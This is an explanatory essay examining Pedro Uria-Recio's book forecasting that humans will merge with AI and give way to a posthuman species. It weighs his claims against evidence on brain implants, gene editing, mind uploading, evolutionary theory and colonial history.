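# Pedro Uria-Recio on merging with machines and what comes after humanity

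## What does Uria-Recio say humans will become?

Pedro Uria-Recio is a Spanish business executive and the author of a 2024 book on artificial intelligence, first called *Machines of Tomorrow* and now *How AI Will Shape Our Future*. Much of the book covers the familiar topics of AI's history, how its algorithms work, and what it may do to jobs, government and the rivalry between the United States and China. More unusually, Uria-Recio predicts that people will gradually merge with AI, first through the devices they carry and later through implants and altered DNA, until their descendants no longer count as human. He calls this process "human-AI interlace". The hope that technology will take people beyond the limits of the human body is much older than the book, and those who hold it usually call themselves transhumanists.

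According to the author biography on the Goodreads page for *Cómo la IA transformará nuestro futuro* (2024), the Spanish edition of his book, Uria-Recio comes from Bilbao, where he took a degree in telecommunications engineering, and later worked as a consultant at McKinsey. He then held a senior analytics post at Axiata, an Asian telecoms group, and became chief analytics and AI officer at True Corporation in Thailand, where his unit used telecoms data to build products for advertising and credit scoring. Money20/20's April 2026 conference biography, *Pedro Uria-Recio*, lists him as chief data and AI officer of the bank CIMB. Although he forecasts new species, his degrees are in engineering and business, and neither biography mentions any training in biology.

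His public speaking has mostly been about business. His July 2025 booking profile on SpeakerHub, *Data & AI Speaker*, lists seven talks, including one on generative AI in companies and another on making money from data. None is about merging with machines, although the profile's description of the book mentions it.

### The book and its versions

Uria-Recio wrote the first version with Randy McGraw, an American executive who had worked for DIRECTV, Singtel and Amazon Japan and was preparing for a doctorate in ministry. It came out on 18 February 2024 with the subtitle *From AI Origins to Superintelligence & Posthumanity*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human intelligence across nearly all tasks. The retitled edition followed in late September, and a bookseller's listing for Uria-Recio's *How AI Will Shape Our Future* (2024) names him as both author and publisher. The new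 subtitle drops "Posthumanity" and lists technologies along with the advice to "stay ahead".

The marketing kept the theme of merging with machines, though. The synopsis of the original edition, Uria-Recio's *Machines of Tomorrow*, included the question of whether synthetic biology (the design of genes, cells and organisms for chosen purposes) would "really lead to human-cyborg coexistence". The synopsis of the French edition, *Comment l'IA Transformera Notre Avenir*, lists the merging of humanity with AI first among the key themes and leaves open only how people become a new species.

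Between October 2024 and January 2025, Uria-Recio also released podcast episodes, most of them on single chapters and none longer than about 15 minutes. Four chapters matter most for the prediction. Chapter 20 covers cyborgs (living bodies with working technological parts), and Chapter 21 covers synthetic biology. Chapter 27 is about mind uploading (copying a brain's structure in enough detail to run it on a computer), and Chapter 29 considers AI as a god. The episode descriptions are a fair guide to what he covers, but they summarise the chapters in the third person and so reveal little about his wording.

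### From phones to new species

In Uria-Recio's account, the sequence begins with phones and AI assistants. They stay outside the body and people can put them down, but he considers them the first strands of the interlace because people already hand part of their thinking to them. In the podcast's account of Chapter 22, he extends this category to future personalised AI companions.

The description of Uria-Recio's *Chapter 20* (2024) moves from wearable devices to bionic organs and brain-computer interfaces inside the body. These interfaces connect the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. He sees two uses for the devices, helping people with disabilities and giving others abilities they would not otherwise have. The second use is central to his argument, because a device that only restores lost function does not take people beyond existing human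 abilities.

Uria-Recio also predicts that humans will redesign their biology by changing the body's own instructions, whereas implants only add parts to it. In an early 2024 interview, TheAIML newsletter's *Author Interview*, he said that AI makes it possible to design DNA, and with it proteins and artificial organs such as hearts. He also spoke of changing human DNA to make people less prone to cancer or give them night vision. The synopsis of Chapter 21, in the same series of episodes as his *Chapter 1* (2025), adds 3D bioprinting, entirely new forms of life and electronics built into living tissue, along with warnings about eugenics and unintended consequences. Whether any of this works well enough to support the prediction is a separate question.

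Uria-Recio's last stage is a change of species. He told TheAIML that people are on the way to becoming "a blended species over centuries", and that they "will eventually evolve into one or multiple new species". He did not explain why there might be several, but he said later in the interview that enhancements will be expensive at first, so the rich will get them first, and society will sort itself into castes according to how far each person has integrated with AI. He expects these groups to diverge biologically. If they diverged for long enough, they could become separate species.

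Uria-Recio is less clear about what these successors would be than about the stages that lead to them. For most of the interview he describes altered people, with printed hearts and better eyes. Yet when TheAIML asked how AI might describe its own rise, he answered with "a narrative of both creating AI and evolving into AI", which places the descendants closer to machines than to people. When discussing religion, he called the emergence of a new intelligent species arguably the most significant religious event in two million years. He seems to mean AI itself there, since he went on to say that people might worship a computer system more intelligent than they are.

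An extract from the book on the Goodreads page *How AI Will Shape Our Future Quotes* goes further, describing humanity's eventual successor as "a novel, superintelligent life form that traces its lineage back to us". Uria-Recio compares the connection to the Neanderthal DNA in modern humans. Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population around 40,000 years ago, and their DNA makes up about two percent of the genome of people with ancestry outside Africa. On that analogy, the new life form would be something else with a trace of humanity in it, rather than an improved humanity. Uria-Recio uses the word "interlace" both for this and for receiving an artificial heart, though someone who would gladly accept the heart might object strongly to such a successor.

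Mind uploading adds another complication, because a mind running on a computer would have no DNA to inherit or redesign. These are different answers to the question of what humans will become, and they call for different evidence, though they could all be branches of one future, which the phrase "one or multiple" species allows.

### No dates, and a good deal of science fiction

Uria-Recio expects the change of species to take "centuries", as he told TheAIML, or "hundreds of years", as the book puts it. He is no more specific than that. He said in the interview that the book avoids timelines because "no one knows", and even for what he calls the mid-term future he would not choose between ten years and a hundred. He is cautious because earlier forecasts failed. In the 1960s researchers expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, within a few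 decades, but funding collapsed in the 1970s. He counts three such "winters" in the history of AI and thinks more are likely. A forecast as loose as "centuries" is hard to prove wrong within anyone's lifetime. His refusal to predict is also odd, because he is sure the change will happen and unsure only about when.

The published interview reads as if somebody had reworded Uria-Recio's answers, so it would be unwise to rely much on any single phrase. The text states that those who tried to predict general AI "must be corrected", where he evidently meant that they had been wrong. It also states that Elon Musk has received a brain-computer interface, when in fact a patient of his company Neuralink received one in January 2024. The outline of the thesis does not depend on such details, and the book extracts and podcast descriptions agree with it.

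Uria-Recio offers pictures of the future rather than dates, and many of them come from fiction. He discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and has a chapter called "Robot in Love" about machines and emotion. Chapter 1 covers stories of artificial beings from ancient China, Greece and India, and Chapter 2 discusses *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". He told TheAIML that he was not confusing fiction with reality and used it "as a lens to consider potential future developments". That is reasonable, since a novel can show what living beside an artificial being might be like and which quarrels might follow, but it doesn't make such a being more likely. Uria-Recio himself points out that the film *2001*, released in 1968, put general AI in the year of its title, when in reality there were not even self-driving cars.

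### Transhumanism, posthumans and two kinds of posthumanism

Uria-Recio defines transhumanism in a passage from his book extracted on Goodreads: "Transhumanism advocates using technology to enhance human capabilities beyond their natural, inherent limitations." He gives ageing, disease and limits on intelligence as examples. Transhumanism is therefore a view about what people should do, and someone could hold it while expecting humans to remain one species for ever.

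Uria-Recio does not always keep to his own definition of transhumanism, which requires exceeding a natural limit on human capability. In another extract he writes that transhumanism is already under way and that the transgender movement is its first widely accepted form, because it prepares people to accept human enhancement. But choosing which gender to live as does not exceed any such limit. He can claim at most that the two are similar, because both involve people deciding for themselves about their bodies and identities.

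Uria-Recio predicts the arrival of posthumans, beings descended from humans, or made by them, but so changed that they may no longer count as human. The related term "posthumanism" has two meanings. It can mean the expectation that posthuman beings will come, or a philosophy that denies humans a central place in the world. The philosophy does not depend on implants, new species or any forecast.

The second sense is the usual one among humanities scholars. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) says its adherents stress the "entanglement" of humans and nonhumans and argue for "flat" ontologies, accounts of what exists that rank no kind of being above the rest. The scholar N. Katherine Hayles gave a practical reason for this outlook in *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview in Right Click Save. She said the belief that human cognition is superior to every other kind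 has helped drive the present ecological crises by leading people to think they are entitled to dominate other species.

Uria-Recio knows both senses but tends to conflate them. In one extract he says posthumanism challenges the view that humans are at the centre of the universe, which is close to Hayles's position. In another he writes that "for posthumanist philosophers" technology produces a new species that can no longer be called human, though many posthumanist philosophers don't believe this. His own prediction fits the first sense. Hayles might well object to it, since a species redesigned for greater intelligence might be even surer of its right to dominate other species.

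### How readers received it

By April 2026 the book averaged 4.31 out of 5 on Goodreads from about 70 ratings, which suggests that ordinary readers liked it. The written reviews are weaker evidence. Of the 21 on the Spanish edition's page, twelve come from accounts that had reviewed nothing else, and all twelve were posted within ten days of one of the two English launches. They may have come from a launch campaign or from friends and colleagues trying to help, and either would raise the average.

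The more useful comments come from readers with reservations. One, in December 2024, praised the book's thoroughness but considered its focus on interlacing a weakness, writing "I doubt it." The same reader thought Uria-Recio had neglected neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modeled on nerve cells, as a path to general AI. Another, writing in Spanish in June 2025, found the content valuable but thought some repetitive passages seemed AI-generated, though they acknowledged that this might be the author's style.

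No scholarly journal or major newspaper appears to have reviewed the book. The trade site AI World Journal did, and a podcast note on that review, AI World Insider's *AI Book Review*, says it was favourable. The note focuses on responsible development and doesn't mention a merger of humans and machines. The European Conservative interviewed Uria-Recio in February 2025 about regulation, jobs, bias and the race with China, but his prediction that humanity will give way to another species did not come up.

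## Which technologies would join people to machines, and could they create a new species?

Uria-Recio expects three technologies to turn people into a new species: brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), synthetic biology and mind uploading. By late 2026, paralysed people were using brain implants at home and doctors had treated patients by editing their genes, but no laboratory had copied even a mouse's brain into a computer.

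### Brain-computer interfaces

A BCI uses electrodes to detect the small electrical pulses that nerve cells produce. Most implants for speech and movement record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. The patient tries to say specific words or make specific movements, and a program called a decoder learns which pulses go with which attempt. For speech, the decoder usually estimates the sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words. A computer speaks the sentence or moves a cursor. The device detects commands meant for paralysed muscles, which is much narrower than reading a mind.

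Casey Harrell has the most impressive record of using a brain implant in everyday life. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and he thinks clearly but has difficulty speaking, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Over about two years with an implant from the University of California, Davis, he produced more than 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute (UC Davis Health, 2026). In controlled tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary, the system got over 99% of words right. In daily life, Harrell rated 92% of his sentences accurate or mostly correct. He used the device for more than 3,800 hours, and it enabled him to work full time, as The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reported. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell says that he also needed to control a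 computer mouse before he could work independently.

Harrell's speed is less than half that of ordinary conversation. Attempting to speak also tires people whose breathing is weak, so a Stanford team asked four people with ALS or stroke to imagine the words instead. The team decoded words from the motor cortex of all four, according to NINDS, the US government's institute for neurological disorders. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* put the participants' rate at 120 to 150 words a minute, but accuracy with a large vocabulary reached at most about 74%. The researchers also worried about decoding thoughts a person meant to keep private, and tested a lock that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a password.

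In September 2026 a team in San Francisco added gestures to speech decoding. Three patients attempted to speak and gesture at the same time, and two of them controlled a full-body avatar. NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) explains that the brain activity for doing both was more than the sum of the patterns for each, so the decoders worked better when the team trained them on combined attempts.

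The San Francisco device is a thin strip of sensors on the surface of the brain. Surgeons place Neuralink's implant in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain itself, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Uria-Recio was mistaken when he said in 2024 that Neuralink's electrodes also sit on the surface. Electrodes inside the tissue can pick up signals from individual nerve cells, but they can also cause injury or shift. Most of the threads in Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, slipped out of place within weeks of his operation, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control of the cursor.

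Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that regulators base their decisions on. Silverman points out that permission for the trial is not approval of the implant, and the company has not announced how many people will take part. Its competitor Paradromics, which is at an earlier stage, announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

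All of these people were ill or paralysed, and the devices restored part of what they had lost. None of the trials tested for the new abilities that Uria-Recio's argument depends on. A healthy person who gave up speech for Harrell's implant would be worse off. Paradromics advertises a platform to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk thinks humans and machines will become one, but those are ambitions. Healthy people may well get a less invasive device first. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez, in a 2025 interview by Catalán, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, mentioned that the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste expects electrodes placed on the skull to let people control their phones by thought within a few years. That would be convenient, but people can already control their phones by hand.

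Uria-Recio also hopes that BCIs will let people communicate directly from brain to brain and offload some of their thinking to computers. Both would require sending information into the brain as well as reading it out. In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues had groups of three people communicate from brain to brain while playing a game like Tetris. In each group, two healthy people watched the game and decided whether a falling block should turn. Electrodes on their scalps recorded each decision, and a magnetic coil passed it to a third player, who could not see the gap below the block. Each message was a single yes or no, with a flash of light in the third player's vision for yes and no flash for no. The groups chose correctly 81% of the time.

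Implants can send more information. In 2021 researchers in Pittsburgh stimulated a paralysed man's brain to give him a sense of touch through a robotic arm, and he completed tasks in about half the time. Sending a whole idea would be harder. Engineers still have to collect training data from each patient separately, which Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls a major barrier to wide use. For two people to exchange ideas, engineers would have to collect this data from both, and scientists understand thoughts far less well than movements of the tongue.

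The biologist Ricard Solé argued in *Rise of the humanbot* (2017) that evolutionary and structural constraints might rule out immortality, intelligent machines and implants that expand thinking. His doubts about intelligent machines now look weak, which is a reason for caution about the others. He thought a person might instead merge with a learning robot through long companionship, as their shared memories became so entangled that the two no longer had separate identities. This would need no surgery, and it is close to the AI companions that Uria-Recio places early in the interlace.

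### Synthetic biology

Uria-Recio's *Chapter 21* (2025) covers AI's part in gene sequencing and protein design, but someone still has to make the chosen change inside living cells, usually with CRISPR. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair disables or alters the gene. A newer method, base editing, changes a single DNA letter without cutting through both strands.

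Whether gene editing could create a new species depends mostly on which cells doctors edit. Descendants can inherit changes made by germline editing, which alters eggs, sperm or embryos, but not changes to a patient's blood or liver cells.

Doctors have successfully treated individual patients with gene editing. For sickle cell disease, they remove blood-forming cells, edit them to make a fetal form of haemoglobin, and return them to the body. The US approved this treatment, Casgevy, in December 2023, after a trial in which 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a mutation that left his liver unable to clear ammonia properly. They used a base editor that they had built for his mutation in about six months. Neither treatment changes what a patient's children inherit.

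Germline editing has a much worse record. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Diéguez told Catalán that researchers are editing human embryos to remove genetic diseases, but that they must destroy the embryos by 14 days and may not implant them. Diéguez does not think the technology is safe yet. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced about $30 million from investors for research into whether embryo editing could be made safe.

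British doctors have made a heritable change without editing any gene. In July 2025 a team in Newcastle reported eight births after moving the parents' nuclear DNA into donated eggs with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to their children.

Uria-Recio's examples are cancer resistance, night vision and printed organs. Cancer resistance has support from animal research. In 2002 García-Cao, Serrano and colleagues described mice with an extra copy of p53, a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying. These mice developed fewer tumours without ageing early. Giving people the same protection throughout the body would probably mean editing embryos, then waiting decades to find out whether it had worked.

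A limited form of night vision is already possible without changing DNA. In 2025 researchers in China described contact lenses containing particles that convert near-infrared light into visible light. Wearers could see flashing infrared signals, even with their eyes closed. The lenses need a strong infrared source, so nobody could use them to walk around in the dark, but they gave healthy people an ability that humans normally lack for as long as they wore them.

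Printed organs are further off. A team in Tel Aviv printed a heart from a patient's cells in 2019, but it was about the size of a rabbit's and could not pump. Even a perfect printed heart would only replace the patient's own, and the patient's children would not inherit it.

### Mind uploading

To upload a mind with present methods, researchers would have to preserve a brain, destroy it by cutting it into extremely thin slices, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software would then trace every nerve cell and connection. The researchers would also need to know how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience before they could run a model of the brain as a program. In the description of Uria-Recio's *Chapter 27*, the possible rewards include digital immortality and emulated astronauts who could fly missions too risky for living ones.

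Uria-Recio cites the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that simulated a small piece of rat brain. The version its researchers published in 2015 had about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, about 2.8 million times as many. An upload would also have to copy a particular person's brain, whereas the team used samples from many rats and filled in most of the connections by rule to simulate a typical piece of rat brain.

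Mapping has advanced since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

Simulating a brain is harder than mapping its wiring. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring into a simple working model and correctly predicted the roles of many particular neurons in feeding and grooming. That was a considerable success, but the model treats its neurons as nearly identical and cannot learn. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and they still cannot derive all of its behaviour from the map. Diéguez told Catalán that uploading is science fiction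 and will remain so. That is a strong claim because it covers the whole future, but nothing achieved so far comes close to refuting it.

Even a perfect copy would leave open whether the person had survived. If the scan did no harm, the copy would wake up in the computer with all your memories, sure that it was you, while you were still sitting in the chair. The two of you would then have different experiences, so it is hard to see how both could be one person. If the scan killed you instead, the copy would be exactly the same, and it seems odd that your death would make it you.

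Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, earlier champions of uploading, answer that a person is a pattern and survives if the pattern continues. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that identity is not what matters, and that having a successor with the right psychological links to you would be about as good as ordinary survival. A better brain map would not settle this dispute, because people on each side could agree about every neuron in the copy. It also would not establish that the program was conscious.

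### What would count as a new species

Children do not inherit their parents' implants. The daughter of two Neuralink users would be born with an ordinary brain and would need her own operation to get one. Of the technologies that Uria-Recio relies on to alter living people, only germline editing changes what their children inherit biologically.

Whether this rules out a new species depends on what "species" means, and Diéguez described two uses of the word to Catalán. Biologists often define a species by reproduction. In this sense, people whose DNA was engineered to be so different that they could have children only with one another would be a new species. Advocates of merging with machines tend to mean a difference in abilities, such as vastly greater intelligence or a much longer life. By that definition, people with implants could be a new species even if they could still have children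 with everyone else.

The definition by abilities suits Uria-Recio better, but it has no obvious threshold. Diéguez does not count people with smartphones, pacemakers or cochlear implants even as "cyborgs". By his standard, most of the interlace so far consists of people using tools.

Under the reproductive definition of a species, Uria-Recio's comparison with Neanderthals weakens his case. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500,000 years ago, yet when the two populations met they could still have fertile children, which is why Neanderthal DNA survives in people today. The castes he foresees are very unlikely to drift into separate species, because they would have only centuries, perhaps ten or twenty generations, and would have to have almost no children with each other in that time.

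Somebody would therefore have to make altered and unaltered people unable to have children together, for example by rearranging chromosomes. They would have to alter a whole population at once, since a single altered person would have nobody to have children with. Parents might want a healthier or cleverer child, but it is hard to see why they would want to limit that child's choice of partners. Diéguez does accept that humans will eventually evolve into something else if they avoid extinction, and he says transhumanists want to get there sooner.

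### People as parts of something larger

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and a globally embedded AI could become parts of a larger individual without implants or edited genes. Their article appeared in *PNAS* in September 2025, and Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces its opening. The change would be a "transition in individuality", in which units that once lived independently become parts of a larger individual and natural selection then acts on the whole. Their main example of such a transition is the complex cell, which arose when two ancient microbes combined.

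Rainey and Hochberg describe AI as potentially "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", in a passage quoted in Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). They see early signs in how AI influences people's choice of partners and careers, and in how much people depend on it for memory and decisions. Humans might end up providing reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub, according to Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Unlike Uria-Recio's enhanced people, the humans in this scenario could remain biologically ordinary while being part of a collective individual.

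Heredity is also a difficulty here, because selection can shape a combination of humans and AI only if the combination has offspring that resemble it. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggested solving this by copying the algorithms on the parents' AI devices to the devices their children receive. He develops the idea in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), where heredity depends on a reliable rule of transmission, whether or not AI ever enters the germline. Implants could then be inherited by custom or law, much as children inherit a language. But families replace and abandon technology far more easily than genes, so the rule would have to hold for many generations.

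Rainey's 2026 article also casts doubt on the version with a single global AI. He writes that such a system could change which people thrive, but would remain largely outside "full Darwinian individuality" unless the human-AI combination reproduced. He considers AI inherited within families the clearest candidate, and discusses AI systems that reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people.

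If such a transition occurred, people might not control the result. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could become the mitochondria. Hochberg is calmer, and told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that the change would not necessarily be threatening, since past transitions also involved a loss of autonomy. Neither man forecasts a transition as Uria-Recio does. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Society, 2026) makes clear that Rainey's article sets out the conditions for a transition and does not predict one.

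Even if humans and AI became a single evolutionary unit, the result might not be the superintelligent life form in Uria-Recio's book. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more the combination would need to be a single mind. Selection can act on a whole ant colony, for example, without the colony having thoughts of its own.

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, expects slower and smaller evolutionary changes. In a November 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, he considered how AI might alter natural selection. Selection is inevitable when genetic differences affect reproduction, he explained in Worldcrunch. If AI companions or matchmaking programs affected who had children, they could gradually change which genes became common. Brooks concluded that these effects will probably be much smaller than AI's effects on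 individual lives and culture, according to SciTechDaily.

Small changes could still add up. In *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Brooks suggests that over many generations people might lose some of their capacity for friendship, trust and intelligence, because those are the traits AI engages most. That would be nearly the opposite of enhancement, and it would happen within one species. But his argument is about natural selection, so it has little bearing on what parents might do deliberately if embryo editing became safe and legal.

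## Does he treat posthumanity as a hope, a risk or an inevitability?

Uria-Recio treats posthumanity as all three, in different respects. He thinks some posthuman successor will come whatever people do. He argues that people improve their chances of survival by joining with AI, but warns that the transition could produce a harsh and unequal society. Two reviewers on the Goodreads page for the Spanish edition of his book picked up different parts of this. In November 2024, one thought AI's progress towards self-awareness seemed inevitable. Another, in January 2026, took the book to mean that the outcome was "all up to us".

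### The same ending every time

In the book extract that compares people with Neanderthals, Uria-Recio writes that superintelligence might lead to utopia, to dystopia and human extinction, or to a mixture. Whichever happens, he writes, "it would not change the long-term outlook of humanity". A superintelligent successor would still emerge, and it would be related to people because they had interlaced with it.

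He sounds less certain elsewhere. In a clip that the futurist Ross Dawson included in Thriving on Overload's *Human AI Symbiosis Compilation* (2025), he says only that the technologies will "potentially" turn humanity into a new species. A January 2025 description from his own podcast includes the phrase "possibly even a transformation of the human species itself". The book extract is better evidence of his considered view, because Dawson's programme edited the clip and somebody else may have written the description.

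Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a commercial digest of the book, gives another reason for his confidence, which is that he sees human biology as a temporary stage that would have changed even without AI. Any species that lasts long enough will very likely change, but ordinary evolution has no tendency to produce a superintelligence, so one can accept that humans will change without accepting the ending he describes.

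The Neanderthal comparison is also much bleaker than his tone suggests. It puts humans in the position of the Neanderthals and superintelligence in ours. The Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, then disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading there. About 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, but the pieces vary from person to person, so geneticists can recover at least a fifth of the Neanderthal genome from people alive today. Some of those genes still affect immunity and skin. But no Neanderthal community, language or way of life survived. If our own future resembled theirs, most people would call it extinction, even if a small part of us were passed on.

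Extinction is the hardest case to fit into his account. Neanderthals left DNA because they had children with modern humans before they died out. If a superintelligence killed everyone before anybody had merged with it, humanity would leave no biological descendants.

Uria-Recio could reply that some people would merge first and only the unaltered ones would die out. This works only if merging happens early enough, and he has given no reason why it must. He could also say that AI descends from people in a looser sense, because people built it and trained it on their writing. But then any AI that outlived us would count as our successor, including one that had wiped us out. The comparison with DNA would also no longer help him, because the inheritance would be cultural.

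The looser sense makes his prediction easier to defend but much less interesting. People who ask what AI will do to humanity usually want to know whether they and their children will live, and how. A prediction that gives utopia and extinction the same long-term result doesn't answer that question.

### Joining AI in order to survive

Uria-Recio argues that people who integrate with AI are more likely to survive than those who stay apart from it, and he compares Mexico's mixed population with Native Americans in the United States. Others advised merging for safety before his book, but his historical comparison makes the advice unusually concrete.

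The argument for merging is serious. When a much more powerful group arrives, people who keep their distance may lose their land and influence, while people who mix with the newcomers have descendants inside the new society. Most Mexicans today have both Indigenous and European ancestors, and the Indigenous share is roughly half on average. In the 2020 United States census, by contrast, 9.7 million people, or 2.9% of the population, identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or in combination with another race. If humans cannot stop superintelligence from arriving, becoming part of whatever follows may be their best remaining choice.

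The history doesn't support the advice, though. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, during the Spanish conquest, and further epidemics followed. Historians disagree about how many people lived there beforehand, but many estimate that the Indigenous population had fallen by 80 to 90% or more by the early 1600s. The people of Tlaxcala won privileges by joining Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs, but the alliance didn't protect them from the epidemics, which devastated them too. Much of the mixing between the Spanish and the surviving Indigenous people was coerced.

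The Cherokee are an even more awkward case for him, because they had integrated a good deal and still lost their land. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution and a newspaper, many of them farmed much as their white neighbours did, and some had married settlers. The United States government forced them west in 1838 and 1839, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died.

Mexico and the United States differed mainly because of numbers and what the newcomers wanted, and much less because of Native people's readiness to mix. Before the conquest, central Mexico was far more densely populated than the lands to the north. The Spanish arrived in small numbers, most of them men, and needed Indigenous people to stay and provide labour and tribute. English settlers more often brought families and wanted the land itself.

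The comparison suggests that human survival would depend on what the superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, wanted from people. Uria-Recio told TheAIML that nobody can predict this. He said that a superintelligence might repeatedly redesign itself, and that preserving its ethics each time would be very hard. It also might not need human workers, as the Spanish did, if it had good robots.

Native peoples who stayed apart did not disappear either. The Cherokee Nation has more than 450,000 citizens. In Mexico's 2020 census, 23.2 million people aged three or over identified as Indigenous, nearly a fifth of that age group, and 7.4 million spoke an Indigenous language. Many of these peoples have survived as communities, not only through descendants with some of their ancestry. Uria-Recio misses that difference because he treats survival as a matter of lineage in his argument.

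### Centuries or a few years

Even if merging protected people, it might come too late. Uria-Recio expects humans to take centuries to become a new species, while some forecasters now expect AI to outperform top human experts within a few years.

These forecasts could be wrong, and Uria-Recio had good historical reasons for refusing to give dates. But they would have to be very wrong for his timetable to work as a survival plan. Brain implants are still in trials with ill and paralysed people, and doctors use gene editing to treat disease. If superhuman AI arrived in 2028, or even in 2048, nearly everyone would still have an unaltered body.

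AI might shorten the gap by designing better implants and safer gene edits, but people would then be relying on a superhuman system for the means to protect themselves from it.

A better reply is that merging has already begun. In Thriving on Overload's transcript of the same clip, Uria-Recio calls the fact that smartphones are outside the body "merely an anecdote". He probably means an incidental detail, from the Spanish *anecdótico*. On this view, the device's location matters little because people already use it to remember, navigate and decide. Software can also spread to billions of people in the time it takes to run one surgical trial.

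The reply has respectable support in philosophy. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook and always consults it. They argued that the notebook does the job of memory so well that it should count as part of his mind. The same might be true of an AI assistant that someone consults all day.

However, the man controls his notebook. No company can rewrite it overnight, charge more for it or use it to sell him things. Someone who thinks with the help of a commercial AI system does not gain control over it by being joined to it. Its owner can do all of these things, and the person would also depend on the system's own aims if it became capable enough to pursue them.

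Alexandra Diening, a neuroscientist by training who co-founded the Human-AI Symbiosis Alliance, makes a related point on Dawson's programme. She says "symbiosis" sounds friendly but in nature includes parasites, which benefit at their hosts' expense. She worries that workers will become more efficient with AI while losing the skills they would need without it. She blames the way companies deploy AI, which she doesn't think has intentions of its own.

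Uria-Recio shares some of this concern. According to Dawson's episode summary in *Amplifying Cognition*, he warned against relying too much on AI and said that people must remain able to think critically. But if everyday reliance counts as merging, and merging helps people survive, he needs a way to tell useful reliance from dangerous reliance.

Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, who studies information systems at the University of North Carolina, proposes on Dawson's programme that AI take over routine tasks while human experts stay involved in high-stakes ones such as medicine, so that somebody remains accountable. This is a sensible rule for a hospital today, but it works less well once the AI is better than the experts, because they may no longer be able to tell when to overrule it.

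### Castes, eugenics and authoritarian rule

Uria-Recio's warnings mostly concern the period before any new species appears. He told TheAIML that people will live in an AI utopia and an AI dystopia at the same time, with some closer to one than the other. This is more plausible than either extreme, since new technology has rarely affected everyone equally. It also means that people could become better off on average while many are miserable.

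Uria-Recio's utopia is qualified. He promised TheAIML three benefits, but the published text lists only two, a cleaner environment and great new wealth. The title of Chapter 22 in his podcast suggests that the third is equity. He said the wealth would go to a select few, with programmes to redistribute it.

The chapter's description mentions universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, among the hopeful possibilities. But Shortform reports that Chapter 23 presents it as a way for governments to control their citizens. Both can be true, because a payment that frees people from bad jobs could also make them afraid to offend the government that pays it, especially if AI had taken the jobs they could otherwise return to.

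In Shortform's account of the castes, a technologically advanced class would rule, and everyone else would have less power the less contact they had with AI. Inequality was already a standard objection to human enhancement, and Francis Fukuyama had pressed it two decades earlier. Uria-Recio adds the idea that people's contact with AI would determine their rank.

In his account, a caste would form because enhancements would be expensive at first, but so were mobile phones, and most adults now have one. A temporary gap becomes a caste only if the people who get ahead can stay ahead. Medicine gives some reason to worry, since drug prices don't always fall the way electronics prices do. Casgevy, the sickle cell treatment, launched in the United States at a list price of $2.2 million. Heritable enhancements could also let rich families pass their lead on to their children.

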